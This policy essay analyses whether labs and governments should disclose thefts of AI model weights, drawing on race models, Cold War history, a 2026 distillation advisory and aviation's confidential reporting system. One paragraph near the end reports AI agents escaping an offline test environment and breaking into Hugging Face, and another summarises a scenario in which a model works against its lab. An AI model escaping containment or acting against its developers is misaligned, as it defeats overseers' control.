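The argument for public disclosure that depends least on measuring its effects is that voters and their legislators have to make decisions about lab security. Legislators must choose whether to make labs isolate their systems, which would slow development, and whether to require reports of thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone. When California removed most such thefts from its bill in 2025, nobody could point to a confirmed case. If there had been one that only a lab and the FBI knew about, the legislators voted under a false impression. A confidential report can inform officials, but it leaves voters unable to judge whether those officials responded well.

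### Why a company might stop looking

Critics of compulsory disclosure reply that a company can avoid announcing an intrusion by never finding it. Suppose a lab faces a 5% chance each year that someone will steal its weights. Better monitoring would raise its chance of noticing from 40% to 80%. Noticing the theft saves the lab $300 million, perhaps by protecting its next model, but announcing it costs $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The monitoring then changes the lab's expected yearly result by

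0.05 × (0.8 − 0.4) × ($300 million − $1,000 million) = −$14 million

and that is before paying for the equipment. If the lab only had to make a confidential report that cost it nothing, the same monitoring would be worth $6 million a year. The numbers are invented, and the gap narrows if outsiders would probably expose the theft anyway. But the incentive is real whenever announcing an intrusion costs the company more than finding it saves.

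A regulator can't easily punish this behaviour. Laube and Böhme (2016) built a mathematical model of compulsory breach reporting in which inspectors can't tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Heavy fines then punish honest companies with poor monitoring as well as dishonest ones, and the model suggests that regulators would struggle to set a fine that did more good than harm.

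Intrusions that companies chose not to look for are hard to count, but there is better evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz (2023) interviewed 69 experts on how companies respond to break-ins. Lawyers often direct the investigation and often advise the technical staff not to write a formal report or list the repairs needed, because the other side might obtain the document in a lawsuit. The lawyers also restrict who can read what is written. A company that follows this advice still investigates, but its own engineers may learn less from the result, and other companies learn nothing.

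Criminals can also exploit a duty to disclose. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called ALPHV said it had reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to announce the hack in time. The four-day rule hadn't yet taken effect, so the complaint had no legal force, but a thief holding a lab's weights could threaten to report the lab in a similar way.

This is a reason to make searching for thefts compulsory along with reporting them, not to keep every theft secret. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it. Without a similar standard for logs, labs have the same incentive to keep poor ones or none. If the law required labs to record all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, keep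 the records for two years and let an outside auditor search them, a lab couldn't avoid announcing a theft by not looking for it.

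## What naming a state thief does to the AI race

The studies of breach announcements covered customers and shareholders. If a foreign state stole a frontier lab's weights, the news would also reach the labs and governments building rival AI models. They might change how fast they work and how many precautions they take, especially if a government publicly named the thief.

People disagree about whether naming a state thief would intensify or ease the AI race. Publicity might frighten the robbed country into speeding up, cutting short its safety tests or attacking the thief's data centres. But it might also get labs to pay for better security, persuade allies to join sanctions and push the two governments into talks. Secrecy could give diplomats time to negotiate before voters demand revenge, but it could also let a few officials start racing against a threat that nobody else can examine.

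### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working well and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

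The model also includes a level of hostility, which is the same for every team. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, meaning choices that no team would gain by changing on its own. When every team knows every other team's capability, the equilibrium is simple:

leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility

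up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would gain by dropping some of its own precautions and overtaking.

Information generally makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and a hostility of 1, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability. But Armstrong and colleagues found that making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own when hostility is low and skill matters little.

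A theft narrows the lead. For example, if the leader has a capability of 2.0 and its rival has 1.6, a stolen model that raises the rival to 1.8 cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| After the theft, when both sides know of it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| After the theft, when public anger has raised hostility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

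If the leader never found out about the theft, it would keep its safety level at 0.8, for a score of 1.2. The thief could beat that with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster would then be about 40%, lower than if the leader had known, but the thief would have won.

Hardly anyone would keep a lab from learning that it had been robbed, even to make the race safer. Once the lab has made a confidential report, the company and the government, which decide how fast to go, both know about the theft, so keeping it from the public doesn't restore the ignorance that reduced the danger. In this model, publicity adds danger mainly if it raises hostility or if other competitors learn something new from it.

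### When luck matters

The highest score always wins in that model, but a research team can be ahead and still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on how decisive the race is, written *m*:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where e is about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 95% if *m* is 30.

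The researchers found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with very hostile states, public knowledge became more dangerous when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reached 6. Below that, closely matched states gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying.

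Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two races from the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have shown a wide gap and might have calmed the Americans. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, publicly showed a narrow gap, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The researchers chose these examples to explain the model, so the examples don't test it. But the missile race does show officials acting on a secret estimate that outsiders couldn't correct.

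News of a stolen model is more like Sputnik, because the robbed side learns that its rival has caught up. A government that thinks the race will soon be over would probably react badly. If the thief has too few chips to run many copies of the model, including that in the announcement might soften the reaction.

The theft can do harm even if no one announces it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. They found that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Stealing an AI model is one way to catch up.

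The race models also leave out most of what people hope publicity will achieve. In these models, labs can't improve their security and states can't sign agreements. Armstrong and colleagues did note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Keeping a rival's secret

Governments have sometimes hidden what other countries were doing. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, used declassified documents to study how the United States handled intelligence about other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. American leaders tended to keep quiet about a programme when they believed that they couldn't reverse it and that news of it would lead other countries to break the rules too. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to organise punishment and reassure everyone else.

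Other countries might break the rules too, to defend themselves if the violation threatens them directly. They might also do so after learning how many others are cheating, because they would expect less disgrace for cheating themselves.

A theft of weights seems to meet the condition about reversal, since it cannot be undone. It is less clear whether exposing the theft would lead other states to steal too. The United States and China agreed in September 2015 not to hack each other for commercial secrets, but few governments now assume that everyone obeys such rules. Carnegie and Carson note that exposing a violation has little effect on the rules if states already think violations are common. The self-defence reason is stronger, because a third country that learned China had a stolen American model might try to steal one to protect itself.

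Hiding violations also has a drawback, because governments that know an enforcer sometimes stays quiet will start to suspect violations that nobody has announced. The enforcer can't get the stolen weights back, but it might prevent the next theft by threatening sanctions, which would give it a reason to publicise this one.

Carson's book *Secret Wars*, reviewed in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), examines why enemies keep each other's secrets. It describes Soviet pilots fighting Americans over Korea in the early 1950s. The CIA knew that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying combat missions daily. Washington said nothing, and the documents came out about half a century later. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. Publicity would have strengthened those at home who wanted a bigger war, and by hiding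 the pilots, Moscow signalled that it wanted to avoid an open challenge.

A government could treat a stolen model the same way, by complaining privately and letting the thief save face. But Winter-Levy points out that the book hardly covers hacking and that exposing covert action has become much easier. A theft from a private company may also be harder to hide than the Soviet pilots were, because the company's investors, cloud suppliers and employees might talk. When F5 announced its breach in 2025 without naming a state, journalists were blaming China within a day. A government that relies on secrecy to keep the peace therefore needs a plan for when the secret gets out. Voters may be angrier about the theft if they also learn that their leaders hid it.

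### *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario for how powerful AI might arrive. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American lab. A monitoring program detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds its own people to the lab's security team, and the president approves cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, which do little serious damage. Months later, the lab finds signs that a newer model is working against it. The lab's overseers must choose between slowing down and staying ahead of a Chinese project about two months behind. In one ending they don't slow down, and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

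The officials in the story learn of the theft privately and retaliate anyway. The story is therefore an argument that secrecy won't prevent a race, but it isn't evidence, because the writers chose what each character would do. Its most useful point is that the damage from a theft may come months later, when someone proposes a pause and someone else objects that the rival is too close.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue instead, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from trying to gain overwhelming power through AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to succeed, and they call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his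 co-authors want governments to make these steps clear beforehand so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

On this view, a theft matters most if it brings the thief close to overwhelming power, and an open accusation could be part of a warning to stop. The view's weakness is that it requires each side to judge the other's progress fairly accurately. Satellites that could count missile silos can't show which model is running inside a data centre, so a state that had stolen a model might seem more or less dangerous than it was.

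### The Soviet bomb, Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

The closest historical comparison is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave Moscow details of the American design. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spying probably saved a year or two. A loose account of the case would be that the public learned of the theft and the United States then rushed to build a hydrogen bomb. The dates rule that out:

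- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
- **3 September:** An American weather plane picked up radioactive traces.
- **23 September:** President Truman announced that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union.
- **30 October:** The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.
- **24 January 1950:** Fuchs confessed to a British investigator.
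- **31 January:** Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.
- **2 February:** British police arrested Fuchs, and the public heard the next day.
- **10 March:** Truman approved an urgent hydrogen bomb programme.

Truman's January decision came 130 days after he announced the Soviet test and three days before the public heard of Fuchs, so public anger about the spying can't have caused it. Some American officials had known since the autumn that Fuchs was a suspect, but they were mainly arguing about the Soviet bomb itself.

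The effect of announcing the test is harder to judge. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb inside the government knew about the test anyway. But the announcement made it easier for outsiders to press for a response. The secret debate became public after Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the new weapon on television on 1 November. Truman would probably have made the same decision without announcing the test, though perhaps later.

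Fuchs's spying is more likely to have influenced the March decision. He had attended an early conference on the hydrogen bomb, and in late February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about what he had passed on, asked for an all-out effort to develop it. They didn't need publicity to be worried either, since the military could learn of his confession from the FBI. Publicity probably did more damage elsewhere. Talks with Britain about sharing nuclear secrets stalled, and six days after the news broke, Senator Joseph McCarthy gave the speech that began his campaign against supposed communists in the government.

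The same might happen after a government announces a theft of AI weights, with officials speeding up AI development because of what they know privately while the public argues about traitors and allies.

### Six Chinese companies, named in September 2026

The nearest recent case is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a public advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024.

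They accused the six companies of distillation, not of stealing weights. The companies allegedly sent millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and trained their own models on the answers. To get around regional bans, they went through resellers and shared premium subscriptions among many developers. A lab can interrupt distillation by closing accounts, but that wouldn't stop someone with stolen weights, who has the original model and doesn't need an account.

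The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence standards, "likely" generally means a 55% to 80% chance, and saying that the government was aware of the activity is a much weaker claim than saying that it ordered it.

The advisory was unusually specific, so outsiders could check some of its claims. NSA, CISA and FBI listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. Neither oddity disproves the main accusation, but a wrong date in an accusation of weight theft would give the accused state an easy reply. The advisory also told labs which usage patterns to watch for,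 and this information was available to the accused companies too.

China's foreign ministry called the claims smears and said that the country's AI came from self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry didn't address the allegations against each company, and that the companies weren't known to have addressed them either. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but offered talks in the same statement. A state accused of stealing weights couldn't defend theft as a normal technique, so it would probably deny everything.

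Eighteen days after the advisory, following a summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The accusation evidently didn't prevent this. The commerce ministry had already said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue, so the accusation probably didn't cause it either.

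In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. It also restricts chip shipments to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) officially explains the rule by saying that Chinese companies could get around existing controls by renting chips abroad. It doesn't mention distillation, though the rule could look like punishment for it.

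ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) links the rule to a more immediate prompt, a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House has passed a bill to control remote access, but it dates from 2025, before the advisory. Senators are considering other bills, including one that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China. The advisory may have helped any of these measures, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

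China warned of countermeasures again on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Three days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Accusations, restrictions and talks thus continued alongside each other through the autumn. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. None of this shows whether any lab sped up or cut back on safety work, which is what the race models are about and what is hardest for outsiders to see.

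### Announcing a theft without naming the thief

A government can decide separately whether and when to announce the theft, accuse a state, and describe what the stolen model can do.

Announcing a hack without naming the thief brings many of the benefits of publicity, and it does little to help the thief once the lab has expelled them. Readers will still guess who did it, as they did after Google's announcement in 2010, but a newspaper's guess leaves a foreign government more room to back down than a president's formal accusation does.

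Accusing a state probably raises hostility the most. But a government that wants allies to join in sanctions will find it hard to avoid, since they will ask whom they are punishing and how strong the evidence is. A government that isn't ready to accuse the state publicly could do so privately first, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents, though it is unclear from the channel's public description whether it covers theft. If the evidence supports it, the government could also name a company or a particular hacking unit, which is milder than naming the country's leaders.

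Describing the stolen model mainly helps defenders, but the effect on the race depends on whether the model was already public. Everyone knows roughly what a released model can do, so describing it gives rivals little. If the model was unreleased, all other countries could learn from a detailed account of its abilities what is now possible and how far behind they are. The government could send those details to defenders privately and publish only the precautions.

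The robbed government could also privately make a more modest request than the return of the weights, asking the thief to store them securely and not pass them on. Both governments would be in danger if a criminal group obtained a second copy, perhaps from a badly guarded Chinese server. The thief might quietly comply while refusing to admit that it had the weights.

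## Confidential reporting for learning: the aviation model

Even if a government handles one theft well, other labs may remain open to the same attack unless they learn which mistake let the thief in. The lab that made the mistake may not want to tell them, since its account could reach a regulator, a court or a competitor. Airline pilots were in a similar position in the 1970s, when the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for them. Proposals about AI now often use it as a model.

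### What one airline knew before the TWA 514 crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) that the crew had descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe.

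Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the details to pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had reason not to tell the FAA about their near-accidents, because it licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them. The agency recognised this, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, and asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA employed aviation researchers and had no power over anyone's licence. It began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

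### From a pilot's report to a warning

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation describes an incident or a hazard, online or by post.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they send an alert, without the reporter's name, to an organisation that can fix it.
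3. The analysts match up reports of the same event, and may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
4. NASA removes whatever would identify the reporter. It sends back the strip from the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date of filing, and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts put the reports they have studied in detail into a database that anyone can search, and NASA destroys the originals.

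The reporter should keep the strip, because it proves that he or she filed a report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence as long as:

- the violation was unintentional
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
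- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it

In June 2026, NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports, according to *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of its safety newsletter. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, and the total has now passed 2.3 million. The increase in monthly reports isn't evidence that flying has become more dangerous, since people may be more willing to report. Because NASA doesn't check whether reports are true and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, the database is useful for discovering problems but unreliable for measuring how common they are.

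NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but many fixes are easy. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing markings by promising to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical parts of a flight. It admits nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

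### Crashes go to a different agency

A pilot can't use the ASRS to keep a crash quiet. The airline must notify the NTSB immediately, and the board investigates and publishes a report that names the companies and agencies involved. The board makes recommendations and publicly grades what each agency does about them, but it can't punish anyone or order changes. By law, the Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation addressed to it.

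Some lesser events also require a report. For example, if aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, the air traffic controller must report it by the end of the shift. Aviation thus keeps confidentiality mainly for mistakes that people could otherwise hide, and requires reports of events that need investigation.

### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) brought together several sets of records in which investigators found signs of the danger. The table shows how many encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport each set contained.

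| Record | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking data: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Tracking data: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Pilots' confidential reports through their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
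| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The two 85s are a coincidence. The 15,214 encounters, about 390 a month, occurred over 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. Not all were near misses, because the rules let a helicopter pass close to an airliner if its pilot could see the airliner and promised to avoid it. The tracking data don't show when that was happening. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are much harder to explain this way.

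In April 2024, an airline pilot reported to the ASRS that, while approaching an airport, they had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers. The pilot asked for better separation on that approach. Nine months later, an airliner and a helicopter collided on a different approach to the same airport.

The NTSB attributes the lack of action mostly to how the FAA handled information it already had. Controllers at the airport had wanted to move or close the helicopter route since a near miss in 2013, but their managers resisted. The controllers then asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying in part that hotspots were for movements on the ground.

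An automated FAA system also flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for rule violations and classified none of the encounters as a near collision. Nobody routinely told helicopter operators that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners' cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

At least one statistic was falsely reassuring. Alarms that instruct a pilot to climb or descend were less frequent near the airport (13.9 per 10,000 flights) than in the country as a whole (21.7), but the equipment suppresses those alarms when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The collision happened at 278 feet. A lab that counts security alerts could be misled in the same way if its least-monitored machines are the ones that hold its model weights.

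The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, most of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter, keep a public database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. Under a 2012 agreement, the board itself could request information from the industry's pooled safety-data programme only about specific airline accidents, and it couldn't publish that information without the programme's approval.

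Hindsight makes a pattern like this look more obvious than it was, but the same complaint still appears elsewhere. In August 2026, NASA's newsletter published a controller's report about jets meeting small planes on an approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote.

### What a lab could report this way

Publishing a security weakness can help intruders, whereas warning pilots about a mountain doesn't make it more dangerous. An intruder who reads that one lab's limits on outgoing traffic failed over a weekend can test the limits at another. Labs would therefore have to fix such a weakness before anyone described it in a public database. Destroying the original reports, as NASA does, would also leave less for a thief to find, provided the lab kept its own logs for investigators.

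Anonymity would be hard to preserve because there are so few labs. NASA received 5,792 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in June 2026, so a reader has little chance of guessing who wrote one. Suppose five labs share **de-identified reports**, with names and other revealing details removed. A reader at one lab can rule out her own, so she has a one-in-four chance of guessing which lab wrote a report from another. If the report mentions a cloud provider that only two of the other four labs use, her chance rises to one in two.

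Leaving out the provider's name would make the report useless if the flaw was in the provider's software. NASA faces the same choice on a smaller scale. In the August newsletter, it replaced some airports' names with "ZZZ" but kept Teterboro's name and the runway number. Nobody could have acted on the complaint without those details.

The organization collecting the labs' reports could make it harder to guess which company a report came from by including the labs' suppliers, which might enlarge the group from a handful of companies to a few hundred. It could also publish incidents in batches, once or twice a year. But a warning about a flaw that intruders are already using can't wait for the next batch. A lab that reports such a flaw should assume that its competitors will work out who reported it, so a legal guarantee that nobody can use the report against the lab would be more useful than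 anonymity.

ASRS reports come from individuals, while proposals for AI mostly cover reports from companies, which could miss a lot. An engineer who left a storage system open by mistake may have more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, and in a team of six her colleagues would know the report was hers. If only the company can file, she has to tell a manager, and the manager has to pass it on. Even at the FAA, which has confidential programmes for its own staff, some people would speak to NTSB investigators only because they had retired or were about to retire.

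A completed theft of weights is a poor fit for this kind of reporting. It is a crime, and like an accident, it has already done harm and needs to be investigated. The FBI would need the names, exact dates and original records that NASA removes or destroys. A lab should therefore report a theft to the government under its own name, and it could share the lessons through a confidential system later.

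Confidential reporting suits events that stopped short of a theft. A lab might discover that a contractor's key still worked three weeks after he left, or that its monitoring had been off all weekend, with no sign that anyone took advantage. It might also catch an intruder who had reached the machines next to the weights. A failed break-in is still a crime, so a rule for AI would have to exclude only crimes committed by the person reporting. The lab could send the intruder's IP addresses to the FBI and the other labs immediately, and later use the confidential system to explain how the intruder got so far.

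Confidential reporting would also suit mistakes in controlling AI models. Arnold and Llerena describe how OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model at another lab had earlier tried something similar and failed, only that lab's staff would have heard the warning, as happened at United in October 1974.

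### Proposals for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that labs could join voluntarily or that a law could require. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out principles for the state's governor and cited the ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. They favour a hybrid of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Arnold and Llerena want to widen the reporting that three states already require.

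| | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Protection for the reporter | What others can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals, voluntarily | NASA | No fine or suspension for most unintended violations | De-identified reports in a public database |
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers | Government, other developers that contribute, and selected experts | Anonymity towards competitors and, if a law requires reports, protection from liability | Safety information, for those taking part |
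| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must, users may | Agencies with expertise in the relevant field | Confidentiality, perhaps with legal protection | Possibly anonymised findings for industry and summaries for the public |
| Arnold and Llerena | Developers must | State agencies, which would pass reports to federal officials and allies | Confidentiality, and the option of anonymised, combined reports | Whatever officials judge suitable for the public or for companies at risk |

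The California proposal mainly covers harm from AI systems after release, so its definitions would need changing to cover a break-in at a lab. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow list of harms, because agencies in other fields have struggled to find the important reports among the trivial ones. The Washington records partly support this, since the 90 compulsory reports about helicopters were among 172,518 reports from controllers in the area. But Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many more kinds of events if each report is short, and that labs could report the less urgent ones periodically.

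For AI labs, Arnold and Llerena's argument seems stronger. If 50 labs and suppliers each sent one report a week, they would send about 217 a month, less than 2% of what NASA received in June 2026. A few analysts could read them all. Underreporting is a more likely problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it, and that legal protection may encourage reporting.

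Kolt and colleagues would encourage labs to report incidents by sharing reports only with labs that contribute their own. A lab could get around this by reporting its trivial incidents and withholding the serious one. The scheme might therefore also require a deposit, which the lab would get back in stages for taking part in good faith, though somebody would have to judge whether it had.

Their examples also include sending complete reports on breaches of model weights to the other developers and the selected experts, as well as to the government. That is too many people to tell while an intruder may still be inside, so the full report should wait until the intruder has been removed.

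The proposals differ most from the aviation system in who receives the reports. Pilots are frank with NASA partly because it can't punish them. Kolt and colleagues want the government recipient to have the legal authority to act on what it learns, and Bommasani and colleagues mention enforcement agencies among those that might receive the information. A lab's lawyers would see either as a reason to report as little as possible. One body that Kolt and colleagues suggest, the AI institute at NIST, is more like NASA because NIST doesn't fine anyone. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

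A warning sent to a body without power can still be ignored, as the pilot's letter to NASA in April 2024 was. The law could require whoever receives a warning about lab security to answer it within, say, 30 days, stating what they have changed or why they have changed nothing. The FAA would have found it harder to leave the helicopter route unchanged if it had been required to answer the controllers in writing in 2013.

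## How confidential channels fail and who checks them

An agency can respond to a lab's warning only if someone there reads it, and the lab may not know whether anyone has. Hackers can also steal information from the agency, and the agency may have its own uses for what it learns. Because the channel is confidential, these failures can go unnoticed for years.

### Too few people to read the reports

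CISA, which would receive reports of stolen weights under CIRCIA, shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Its acting director told Congress in March 2026 that a government shutdown had reduced the number further. CISA planned to hire more than 300 people, but about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). Five Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO in August to examine the damage, noting in their letter that the administration's 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more posts (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

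CISA had gone almost 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio in November (DiMolfetta, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, 2026). Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio gave only high-level answers when senators asked how he would restore the agency.

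When CISA proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it expected roughly 25,000 reports a year, or about 100 every working day. Analysts could easily overlook a lab's cautious one-page notice among so many. CISA revised its form in November partly to help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). A lab can help by putting "model weights may have been stolen" in the first line.

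An analyst who had read the report would have questions, so if nobody calls within a day, the lab should assume that nobody has read it and phone. The lab should also send the same one-page report to the FBI, which takes a few minutes, so that it isn't relying on one understaffed office.

### A break-in at CISA

Chemical plants used to tell CISA which dangerous substances they held, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect themselves. On 23 January 2024, an intruder got into an Ivanti remote-access device that served the system holding those files. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to secure their Ivanti devices. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline.

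In its letter to the companies, CISA (2024) said it had found no evidence that the intruder had copied any files or got beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, but it couldn't rule out that the intruder had seen some of them. The letter is dated 20 June, 146 days after CISA discovered the break-in. Journalists had reported the attack in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. F5 and AT&T both told the public sooner about thefts of their data.

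The files went back to 2007, and the programme that collected them had lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. Reports on break-ins at AI labs would be at least as attractive to a spy, so the agency should delete each report's technical details by a set date or move them to a computer with no outside connection. The lab can keep the most sensitive pages itself and let an analyst with a security clearance read them there. If an intruder reaches the agency's copies, the agency could be required to notify the lab within 72 hours, the same deadline it plans to set for companies.

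### When the agency wants something else

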